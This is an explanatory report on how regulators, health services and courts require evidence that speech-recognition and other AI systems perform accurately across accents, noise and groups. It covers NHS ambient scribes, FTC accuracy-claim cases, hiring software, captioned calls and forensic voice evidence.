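Suppose the company decided in advance that, for each first language, at least 85% of the software's marks must be within half a grade of the examiners', and that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above that figure. In a test of 300 Vietnamese speakers, 88% of the marks are that close, but the interval runs from about 84% to 92%, so the company has not shown that the software meets the limit. Testing 1,200 speakers with the same success rate would narrow the interval to between 86% and 90%, which would be enough. Until it has shown this, the company can have human examiners mark the Vietnamese speakers, and it should say so in the instructions.

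## What health regulators and health services ask for

An ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes, has to cope with almost everything that makes speech hard to recognise. The patient may be in pain, wear a mask or speak English as a second language, the microphone may be a phone on the desk, and a toddler may be crying. In Britain, the rules that hold medical device manufacturers responsible for how their products perform do not cover most scribes, so hospitals and general practices have to find out for themselves how well scribes work.

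In most scribes, a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a language model turns it into a structured note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the language model relies mainly on the transcript, so a wrong medicine or dose in the transcript can end up in the patient's record. The language model can also make its own mistakes, such as leaving out a symptom.

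### The NHS guidance

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises health and care organisations that want to adopt a scribe. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's summary, dates the current third version to 29 July 2026. NHS England warns that scribes' performance may vary with some accents and regional dialects, and for people who speak English as a second language or have speech disorders or impairments. It tells buyers to confirm that a product works well for staff and patients with different accents.

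The appendix lists questions for buyers to put to the supplier and to their own technical staff. Several of them concern sound and speakers:

- Does the product record through dedicated equipment, with one or more microphones, or through something like a smartphone?
- Can it capture everyone present, including relatives and children?
- Does it reduce background noise, boost weak signals or filter out unwanted frequencies?
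- Does it remove interruptions or long silences?
- Can it handle differences in age, gender, accent and dialect, and disorders such as aphasia?

These are good topics, but most of the questions can be answered yes or no, and "yes" is not always the better answer. Noise reduction and silence removal can delete quiet or hesitant speech, which is a particular risk for patients with aphasia. Any supplier can answer yes to the last question. A buyer would learn more by asking for the error rate in each group and the number of speakers used to measure it.

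NHS England also wants staff to know that the microphone's position and its distance from the people speaking can affect the results. A clinic can check this by recording one staged consultation with the microphone in several places.

Once the scribe is in use, the buyer should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and compare its findings with the supplier's reports. It should also watch for groups of patients who hesitate to use the service because they object to the scribe. Accuracy tests would not detect this, because those patients would not be in the recordings.

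NHS England sets no maximum error rate and does not ask for results broken down by accent. Buyers have to define their own measures of accuracy. The appendix suggests 99.9% uptime, but an AI scribe could meet that figure and still record medicines incorrectly for patients with Glaswegian accents.

Two NHS safety standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to document the product's clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that uses it. A hospital would have to identify for itself a hazard such as an AI scribe dropping the word "not" in a noisy room, and could then set its own limit on how often that may happen.

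### A registry of self-certified suppliers

NHS England also runs a national registry of scribe suppliers. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), the notice that invites suppliers to apply, lists what each one has to file. This includes:

- an assessment under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's checklist for digital products, with the supporting certificates;
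- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study;
- a video of up to three minutes for each capability;
- a form on how the product connects to patient record systems;
- a document on performance and monitoring, which has to cover accuracy, the product's boundaries and bias;
- a signed declaration about the product's capability, functionality and performance.

A procurement team then checks that nothing is missing and gives feedback on the videos, but it does not test the product. A supplier can choose the speaker, room and microphone for its video, and can presumably record it as many times as it likes.

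NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers on 8 October 2026 and leaves all assurance and decisions to the local NHS organisation. The public notice, like the guidance, contains no accuracy threshold and no requirement to report results by accent. The detailed questions are in an application pack on a procurement portal, and NHS buyers can ask for the evidence that suppliers filed. A buyer should request the performance document itself, because being listed shows only that the supplier submitted one.

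The registry is still an improvement on what buyers had before. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 121 scribe products, found that 88 had an explicit data-protection statement but that supporting evidence was rarely available. Getting access to 51 of the products required contacting the company or booking a demonstration.

### Which scribes are medical devices

Until July 2026, a supplier also needed to register its scribe as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, to join the registry. Then the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published guidance under which most scribes are not medical devices at all. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) works through nine examples, which come down to the following:

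| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Summarises it for the clinician to review | No |
| Sorts the information into lists, such as current medicines, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter for review | No |
| Offers "insights" with suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
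| Only summarises, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |
| Drafts a report and recommends diagnoses | Yes |

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the labelling, instructions and advertising. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt the software if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. Two companies could therefore sell identical software that makes the same errors in recognising a Scottish patient's speech, and only the company that makes medical claims would be selling a medical device.

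NHS England edited the registry notice on the same day. The list of what suppliers must demonstrate no longer includes Class I registration, although the opening paragraph still requires them to hold it.

The old requirement did not mean that anyone independent had tested a scribe in a noisy room, because manufacturers of Class I devices generally certify themselves and only products in Class IIa and above need approval from an outside body. But the maker of a medical device must hold evidence that the device works as claimed, monitor its performance after sale, investigate problems and report serious incidents to MHRA. A company whose scribe only transcribes or summarises no longer has these duties under device law.

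Device law therefore covers a program that looks for tumours on X-rays, which no accent can affect, but not a program that has to understand every patient at a surgery. This gap can matter for regulated products too. A diagnostic tool is a medical device, but if it takes its information from a scribe's note, that note may contain errors made by software that isn't one. A manufacturer that tested the tool only on notes written by people would not know how it responds to those errors.

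In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising a consultation involves judging what matters, so a scribe influences decisions whatever its maker intends. The college also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, replies in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that most scribes are administrative tools and that treating them as medical devices was only a cautious interim position. It adds that NHS buyers can still require medical device status in their contracts.

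MHRA's reading of the law seems fair, because the legal definition of a medical device depends on purpose. The college has the better argument about risk. If a note records a drug allergy as "no allergy", the patient is in equal danger whether the software was meant for administration or diagnosis. But restoring Class I status would not by itself produce results broken down by accent or noise level. NHS England could get those results more directly by requiring them for the registry, without a change in device law.

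### How scribes cope with noise

The largest comparison of scribes with people comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, where Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five staged primary-care visits to 11 scribes and 18 clinicians. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives average scores out of 50 for three of the visits:

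| Visit | Clinicians | Scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain, with both people wearing masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with neither | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

The clinicians worked from the same recording and wrote their best notes of the three, so the speech was still intelligible despite the noise. The masks seem to have had much less effect than the noise. However, each condition appeared in only one visit, so some of the difference may come from the medical problem or the actors rather than the noise.

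A hospital cannot use these results to choose a product. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors. An average score of 20.3 could come from one scribe that performed well and several that produced almost nothing useful.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 simulated consultations to isolate its effect. They built their own scribe from Whisper and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model, and kept all its settings fixed while they varied the noise. Another language model compared each note with a list of facts that physicians had checked. This model counted a note as unsafe if the note had at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk.

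Without added noise, 13.6% of the notes were unsafe. Steady noise like that in offices, cafeterias and traffic raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. Other people's speech raised that share far more, to 66.9% even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB.

The examples show how a few wrong words can do a lot of harm. A patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. Severe pain that had lasted two hours was recorded as lasting two days. When another patient said he didn't see a circular rash, the transcript left out the negative.

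This was a research system, and a commercial scribe may filter noise better or use several microphones. The grading also relied on a language model, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Still, a supplier that advertises a rise of less than one point in word error rate has not shown that its notes are safe in noise, and the buyer needs data on errors in the notes themselves.

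Jiang and colleagues also tried a remedy, a second step that deleted safety-critical statements from the note unless they came with an exact quotation from the transcript. This reduced the number of unsafe notes in heavy noise, mainly by removing things nobody had said. It cannot catch a misheard word, because the misheard word is in the transcript and the quotation will match.

### Accents, second languages and interpreters

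The evidence on accents is more reassuring, but it comes from easier tests. Two of the five visits in the veterans' study had accented speakers, and in those two the clinicians' lead over the scribes was not statistically significant. With only two visits and few notes for each, the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage. An accent that made the clinicians' and scribes' notes equally worse would also not have widened the gap between them.

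In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (2026), Draper, Leake and colleagues tested one AI scribe in a simulated surgery in Bristol. They turned transcripts of five consultations into scripts and had synthetic voices read them in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, sometimes as the patient and sometimes as the doctor. They also recorded people with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents reading the patient's part. The number of errors in the notes did not differ significantly by accent. Most errors were omissions, and invented or inaccurate statements were rare.

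*Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* reports 70 consultations in total, or about five for each accented voice. That is enough to rule out a very large gap in accuracy but not a moderate one. The researchers chose accented voices that were easy to understand, and every speaker used the same words. The test therefore covers accent but not dialect, since a Scottish voice reading a standard script never says "wean" or "I'm no well". For the same reason, it leaves out the grammar and hesitations of second-language speakers.

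The same scribe transcribed recordings of people with a cleft palate almost perfectly, but it was far less accurate for people with a phonological impairment, who replace or drop certain sounds in a regular pattern, such as saying "tat" for "cat". These recordings were not medical conversations, so the researchers could check only the transcripts. Draper and colleagues recommend that clinics validate a scribe across their own patients' accents and impairments and report performance for each group.

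A scribe's language model may explain part of the good result for accents. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that Whisper and a related system made significantly more errors on clinical texts spoken by non-native English speakers. Correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, restored the lost accuracy. A language model can often use context to correct "die beaters" to "diabetes". Context helps less when two medicines or doses are both plausible, and a wrong but plausible correction may be harder to notice than the original error.

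*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested scribes on simulated visits in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made mistakes. The scribes carried interpreter errors into the notes, in patterns that varied with who was speaking and the type of error. A scribe that processes both languages has the patient's original words and could in principle flag where the interpretation differs from them.

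Few tests resemble the hardest consultations. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how researchers evaluate scribes, notes that most published studies involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. In Singapore, consultations commonly mix English with Mandarin, Malay or Tamil while several relatives join in. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes one of the tougher tests, in which 16 specialists saw actors playing patients at a veterans' simulation centre, sometimes with a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions.

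### Does the clinician's review catch the errors?

The standard reply to these concerns is that a scribe only writes a draft. MHRA assumes, in its examples of products that are not devices, that a clinician will check the output. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders that the head of MHRA also signed, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe generates before they rely on it for a patient's care. If review reliably caught the mistakes, a scribe that did badly with some accents would take up more of the clinician's time but would not harm the patient.

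Clinicians catch some errors in AI-drafted notes. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they describe correcting misspelled names of chemotherapy drugs and other errors that they linked to accents or unclear audio. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included instructions about a different patient's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come into the room to discuss them.

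Those errors stand out to anyone who knows the patient, but others do not. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* distinguishes obvious changes in meaning, such as a tooth that is "measly angulated", from invisible ones, such as "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine". The researchers found that spotting a wrong side took vigilance even when they were looking for mistakes. Better software may make these errors harder to catch, since a clinician who has read fifty clean notes in a row has less reason to read the next one closely.

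Omissions are even harder to find, because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page. They are also the most common error. Medical Economics (2026) reports on an evaluation of an AI scribe in real use. Physicians reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes that 31 doctors had produced with it. Of these 356 notes, they found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% free of significant errors.

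That is a good result for a draft, but a doctor with 20 patients a day would still get about one seriously flawed note a day. If the doctor caught nine out of ten, one would enter the records roughly every two weeks. The 5.3% includes only the errors that the reviewers noticed.

Researchers still need to find out what share of the errors in drafts clinicians catch in practice. Taylor Anderson, who led a 2025 study of five AI scribes, told Federal Practitioner that research had not examined the notes that go into patients' records after editing. Anderson's study found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, but these too were errors in drafts. To measure the effect of review, researchers could plant known errors in drafts and count how many the clinicians correct, or compare signed notes with recordings of the visits.

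Review may also work worst for the patients whose speech scribes handle least accurately. A doctor who struggled to follow a patient's accent has no clear memory to check the draft against, and may trust a fluent draft more than their own impression. A doctor who speaks no Spanish cannot notice that an interpreter changed the dose. Review is a much stronger safeguard when the doctor understood everything and only the software made a mistake.

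### Who should run the tests

A hospital that follows the NHS advice and checks accents itself must review many notes. Suppose 5% of notes for native English speakers contain a significant error and the hospital wants to know whether the rate is twice as high for second-language speakers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 430 notes from each group, before allowing for similarities between notes from the same doctor. If comparing a note with its recording takes 15 minutes, the review takes more than 200 hours. NHS England limits pilots to four months, and a small general practice could not do this much work.

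It would also be wasteful for every buyer to repeat the test. The registry has 30 suppliers, and one set of staged consultations, with patients from the main accent groups and a few levels of noise, would be enough to test them all. NHS England could run the test or pay a laboratory to run it. The registry's terms would have to allow NHS England to publish results by product, which the researchers at the Veterans Health Administration could not do. As with public leaderboards, some of the recordings would need to stay secret.

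Local checks would still be necessary, because no shared test includes a particular clinic's rooms and patients, but they could be much smaller. A practice that already knew how a scribe performs with Bengali-speaking patients would mainly need to confirm that its own microphones and rooms do not make the scribe less accurate. For the period after these checks, the July letter to NHS leaders says contracts should give buyers the right to monitor performance and address new risks, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

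### The US Food and Drug Administration

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), together with MHRA and Canada's health department, published ten principles of good machine learning practice that set out in more detail what evidence on different patients and equipment should look like. The people in a manufacturer's studies should represent the patients who will use the device, the test data should be independent of the training data, and tests should take place under clinically relevant conditions. Manufacturers should also consider how well the clinician and the software perform as a team, which for a scribe would mean testing the signed note as well as the draft.

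In January 2025, the FDA turned many of these ideas into draft guidance for companies seeking permission to sell AI-enabled devices. The agency recommended that they describe the sites and equipment their data came from and report performance both overall and for relevant patient subgroups. A company with a voice-based diagnostic device would therefore need to consider which microphones and whose voices it had tested. The guidance was still a draft when the agency returned to the subject that September, and even final FDA guidance normally consists of recommendations that a company can meet in another way.

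The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices once they are in use. The agency observed that companies evaluate many of these devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave in changing conditions. Patients, clinical practice, equipment and the way people use the product can all change.

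The FDA asked for comments on which measures and data sources hospitals and companies use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they divide the work between human reviewers and automatic monitoring. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency said the request was for discussion and was not a proposal, so it created no new monitoring duties.

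All of this applies only to medical devices. US law excludes much administrative software from that category, so the FDA's recommendations probably won't cover an AI scribe that only documents the visit. British device law doesn't currently cover such a scribe either. An American hospital can still use the recommendations in its contracts, and ask a scribe's supplier for results by patient group, site and microphone before it signs.

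## Rules on advertising, hiring, captioned calls and forensic evidence

Consumer law forbids a company to advertise an accuracy figure it has no evidence for, even if its product is an ambient scribe that falls outside medical device law. Several other laws that were not written for AI can also require proof of performance, but the kind of proof differs. An advertiser needs evidence for whatever it claims. An employer may have to justify a selection test that rejects one group more often than another, and a forensic expert may have to show that a method works on recordings as poor as the one in the case.

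The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive advertising. Its recent AI cases show most clearly what a regulator accepts as evidence of accuracy. The three sellers discussed here, IntelliVision, Workado and Evolv, all settled without admitting the allegations.

### Face recognition with "zero" bias

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that let people unlock a home security system by looking at it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. IntelliVision also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

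IntelliVision had sent its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates in the published results differed by sex and region of birth. By December 2023, the company ranked outside the top 100 for false non-matches, which are failures to recognise the same person in two pictures. The FTC also alleged that the company had produced its "millions of faces" by making many altered versions of images of about 100,000 people. Altered copies can help software recognise a face in dim light, but they don't increase the number of different people in the data.

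No company could have proved IntelliVision's bias claim as worded, because testing a finite number of people can't show that the difference between groups is exactly zero. IntelliVision could have named a margin and tested whether the difference stayed within it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record how many images it used, how many different people appear in them, any changes it made to the images' lighting or angles, and any skin tone data it collected. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025), the FTC announced the final order on 14 January.

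The order sets no minimum number of people for a test and no maximum gap between groups. But the company must keep any test that contradicts its claims, which makes it risky to run several tests and advertise only the best one.

### A text detector outside its domain

Workado sold a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says that the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. The model was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that was not academic. CyberScoop reports that, according to the complaint, Workado took the model from Hugging Face's public collection and had not built or trained it.

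Workado was selling the model for use outside its domain, in the terms of ISO's draft standard. A company that puts its own brand on an open speech recogniser could easily make the same mistake by advertising call-centre software with the developer's score on audiobooks.

The 53% figure is also hard to interpret, because an FTC press statement gives it for "general-purpose content" without making clear what share of the test texts came from AI systems. If all of them did, the detector missed nearly half, and the figure doesn't show how often it wrongly labels human writing as AI. A program that labelled every text "AI" would score 100% on such a test. If half the texts came from people, 53% would be barely better than chance.

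The FTC's *Decision and Order* for Workado, issued in August 2025, would expose this kind of ambiguity to an investigator. Workado must keep the test data and documents on:

- why it chose its methods and measures;
- where the data came from and how many examples belong to each category;
- how it kept training data out of the test;
- why the data suit the product's expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including tables that separate the two kinds of error.

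The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". Timeliness matters for this product because a test on text from 2023 chatbots is weak evidence of its accuracy on text from later ones. It also matters for speech recognition whenever a supplier replaces its model.

Customers can't easily see any of this evidence. According to the FTC's analysis, Workado would have to post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't require this, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement". Two advocacy groups also asked for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records were enough.

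That reply is a reasonable response to one false claim, since independent testing is expensive and Workado can comply by making no claims. But it means that no one outside the company checks the evidence unless the FTC asks for it. A buyer who wants to know whether the figure applies to its own texts should ask for the same records before signing.

### Weapons scanners and their sensitivity

Evolv makes walk-through scanners for schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that they detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, so people don't have to empty their pockets. The FTC alleged that a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that is the share of unarmed people who set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would have about 500 false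 alarms every morning.

A scanner can detect most weapons at one setting and ignore most laptops at another, yet have no setting that does both. The police cameras in London and Cardiff had a similar tradeoff, with a lower threshold producing more false alerts. A seller that quotes the detection rate from one setting and the false alarm rate from another can therefore give two accurate figures that the product never achieves together. The court order in FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) addresses this by listing detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both together as three separate claims, each of which needs evidence.

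*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) quotes Evolv's marketing, which claimed that a "fully independent third party" had tested the product in a real-world environment. The complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and remove unfavourable results from the report. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of that report, both based on a 2021 test at a stadium in Ohio. The 25-page public version showed the scanner doing relatively well. A 52-page version, which became public by mistake, gave a detection rate of 58% for knives.

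A test in a real stadium can still mislead if the seller controls what is tested and what is reported. Evolv disputes the allegations and told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products.

A later trial in the New York subway had a lower rate of false alarms. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans (4.3%), along with 12 knives and no guns. The rate may be lower because subway passengers carry fewer laptops and binders than students, or because the scanners were on another setting. Even so, about nine in ten alarms were false if each knife set off one alarm. As with the police cameras, nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed.

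The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had already had a chance to see how the scanners performed. Buyers of speech software might likewise find it harder to argue after a long pilot that the advertising misled them.

### A buyer that did not test

The FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used AI rather than selling it. From 2012 to 2020, hundreds of its stores used face recognition to look for people whom staff had linked to shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these led employees to follow customers, search them or call the police.

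Many of Rite Aid's reference pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to the FTC's advice to businesses, one supplier had warned that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful". Rite Aid had a policy on image quality but regularly used blurry pictures taken in low light. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that one person's picture generated over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all alerts in the period. A single bad picture can therefore do far more harm than its share of the database suggests, and an average error rate would not reveal this.

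Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not asked its suppliers for test results, and did not track false matches afterwards. The FTC treated this failure to take reasonable precautions as unfair to customers, a legal theory that, unlike the one in the advertising cases, did not depend on anyone's claims about accuracy. A seller can avoid having to prove a claim by not making it, but that does not protect a company that uses a system in a way likely to hurt people.

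A federal court entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *Decision*. The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. For other automated biometric surveillance, it requires a programme of testing, training and written assessments. Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that the company may not use such a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" of its accuracy. Rite Aid must also stop using a system that creates a risk of harm or discrimination. These conditions come close to requiring Rite Aid to show that the system works in its own stores, with its own cameras and pictures, because a supplier's results on passport photographs would be weak evidence of accuracy there.

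### Job interviews

Employers increasingly interview applicants by recorded video, and some use software to transcribe or score the answers. The EU's AI Act classifies such scoring as high-risk. In the United States, applicants are protected mainly by anti-discrimination laws.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the tax software company Intuit. She had to take a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person, then denied her the promotion and advised her to practise "active listening". The groups also argue that automatic speech recognition works worse for deaf and non-white speakers, so assessments that depend on it put them at a disadvantage.

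Intuit and HireVue both said that the complaint had no merit. Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in the interview. If no software scored the applicant's answers, a speech recogniser's errors on deaf speech cannot have lowered her score. HireVue's reply does not address the allegation about captions, however, because an applicant who cannot follow the questions is at a disadvantage whoever marks the answers. The groups filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigate such allegations. The filing did not establish whether the software was accurate.

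In 2025, the Australian legal researcher Natalie Sheard drew attention to one job interview company's own word error rates. They averaged less than 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12% to 22% for non-native speakers from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China. In a 300-word answer, a 10% rate means 30 errors and a 22% rate means 66.

These figures don't show how many applicants lost a job. Most of the errors might have little effect on an applicant's score, or the scoring program might give a low mark for vocabulary because the recogniser had replaced the applicant's technical terms. To find out, a tester could score the transcripts before and after people correct them, and count how many applicants pass with one version but fail with the other.

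US employment law has traditionally focused on that last step. Under a long-used rule of thumb, a selection test deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of native speakers pass and 45% of second-language speakers do, the ratio is 75%, and the employer may have to show that the test measures something the job requires. The law protects national origin rather than accent itself, but the two are closely linked. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

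An employer needs both pass rates and error rates, because two groups can pass at the same rate even when the software makes more errors with one of them. Suppose second-language applicants are better qualified on average, but the recogniser garbles their answers. Their pass rate could then equal everyone else's, and the four-fifths rule would show no disparity, even though some of them lost the job because of the software's errors.

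### Captions for phone calls

Captioned phone services show people with hearing loss the other person's words as text while they listen. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees these services and decides which companies can recover their costs from a fund that telecommunications companies pay into. At first, a human assistant listened to the call and repeated the words to speech recognition software trained on the assistant's voice. In 2018, the FCC allowed companies to provide fully automatic captions, without an assistant.

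The FCC has a stronger position over caption companies than the FTC has over advertisers, because a caption company needs the FCC's approval before it can be paid. It therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by making no claims. In 2020, the FCC proposed measuring caption quality by accuracy and delay, and asked for comments on how to do so.

Accuracy and delay need to come from the same test. A recogniser that waits for the end of a phrase can use the later words to correct the earlier ones, so it makes fewer errors but shows the text later. A company that reported accuracy at a slow setting and delay at a fast one would mislead in the same way as a scanner company that quotes results from two sensitivity settings.

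Either measure can show the effects of noise or accent only if the test calls include them. The person reading the captions can choose a quiet room, but the captioned speech comes from the other caller, who may be a doctor's receptionist with a strong accent in a busy waiting room. A fair test would therefore vary the other caller's voice, surroundings and phone, and report the results for each separately. It should also count errors in names, times and doses separately.

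Removing the assistant clearly improves privacy, because no stranger listens to the call. It also removes someone who might notice that a caption makes no sense. A comparison of the two kinds of service should use the same calls for both, including some that are hard for the assistant as well.

### Voice comparison in criminal cases

Forensic experts compare two voice recordings to help a court decide whether the same person is speaking in both. *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* (Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes, 2023) defines validation as demonstrating that a method does what its users claim. The rules for criminal courts in England and Wales let a judge consider the validity of an expert's methods when deciding whether the evidence is reliable.

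The two recordings in a case are rarely alike. One might be a threat shouted into a mobile phone, and the other a calm police interview. Shouting and the phone line both change a voice, so the same person can sound different in each recording and two people can sound more alike. A system that made errors on 1% of pairs of clean studio recordings might make far more on pairs like this. A validation test should use pairs that differ in the same ways as the recordings in real cases. It should also include speakers with similar accents, since police are unlikely to confuse a Glaswegian with a Londoner.

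Automatic systems are simpler to test because a laboratory can run one version of the software on hundreds of such pairs and count the errors. Kirchhübel and colleagues note that researchers agree on how to do this. But when they wrote, UK courts admitted only comparisons by human experts, who listen closely and measure features such as pitch and vowel sounds.

Kirchhübel and colleagues propose testing the expert on complete comparisons with known answers, rather than validating each feature separately, as some researchers had suggested. They consider separate validation unworkable because there are too many features, recording conditions and regional varieties, and because every step involves the expert's judgement.

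Testing is difficult because there are few experts and each would need to complete many comparisons. At the time, the UK field consisted of about five people working alone and one company with four analysts. An expert who completes 30 test comparisons without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as about 10%, by the same rule that applies to the pharmacy's doses. A test that covered shouting, whispering, phone lines and several dialects would need many more comparisons, and one expert's results are a poor guide to another's accuracy.

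### Automatic transcripts as evidence

A jury may read a transcript to learn what a suspect said. Harrington told a House of Lords committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that experts in forensic speech and audio do not have to follow the Forensic Science Regulator's code, which requires other forensic disciplines to validate their methods. She also knew of no national guidance for police employees who transcribe poor recordings.

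Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, sees no place at present for speech recognition on very poor recordings. In a test on a conversation in a noisy pub, one commercial system transcribed "onion bhaji" as "Nicki Minaj" and another transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". Nobody would believe the first error, but the second could mislead a detective who already suspects the speakers of dealing drugs.

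People make such errors too. Police once believed that the speakers in a recording were discussing the weight of drugs, but an expert found that they were discussing how much they could lift at the gym. Experts try to avoid such errors by starting without any information about the case. But an expert transcript of an indistinct recording takes 60 to 100 times the length of the recording to produce, so ten minutes of audio can take 10 to 17 hours. Police forces therefore have a reason to want a faster method.

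For clearer recordings, such as police interviews, Harrington thinks software could produce a first draft for a person to correct. Accuracy would still vary between suspects. In her research on West Yorkshire speech, a recogniser transcribed "muddy" as "moody", and Whisper had a 30% error rate on one speaker who mumbled.

Human checking is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Harrington and her colleagues asked people to correct automatic transcripts. Where a speaker said "But yeah, no", the software had written "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of the participants corrected it, even though they had the recording and were looking for errors. Reading the wrong words first makes people more likely to hear them. The 40% figure comes from one phrase, so it isn't a general rate for how well people check transcripts.

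Validation is also hard with covert recordings, because often nobody knows what the speakers really said. Testers can instead stage a conversation in a busy pub and record it with a phone hidden in a coat. As in the AMI meetings, they can place a second microphone close to the speakers to establish the correct words.

Several police forces told Harrington's team that they were exploring automatic transcripts of emergency calls and body-worn video, where the important speech is often far from the microphone. Some evidence storage systems already produce a transcript with one click, so an officer may well read it before listening to the recording.
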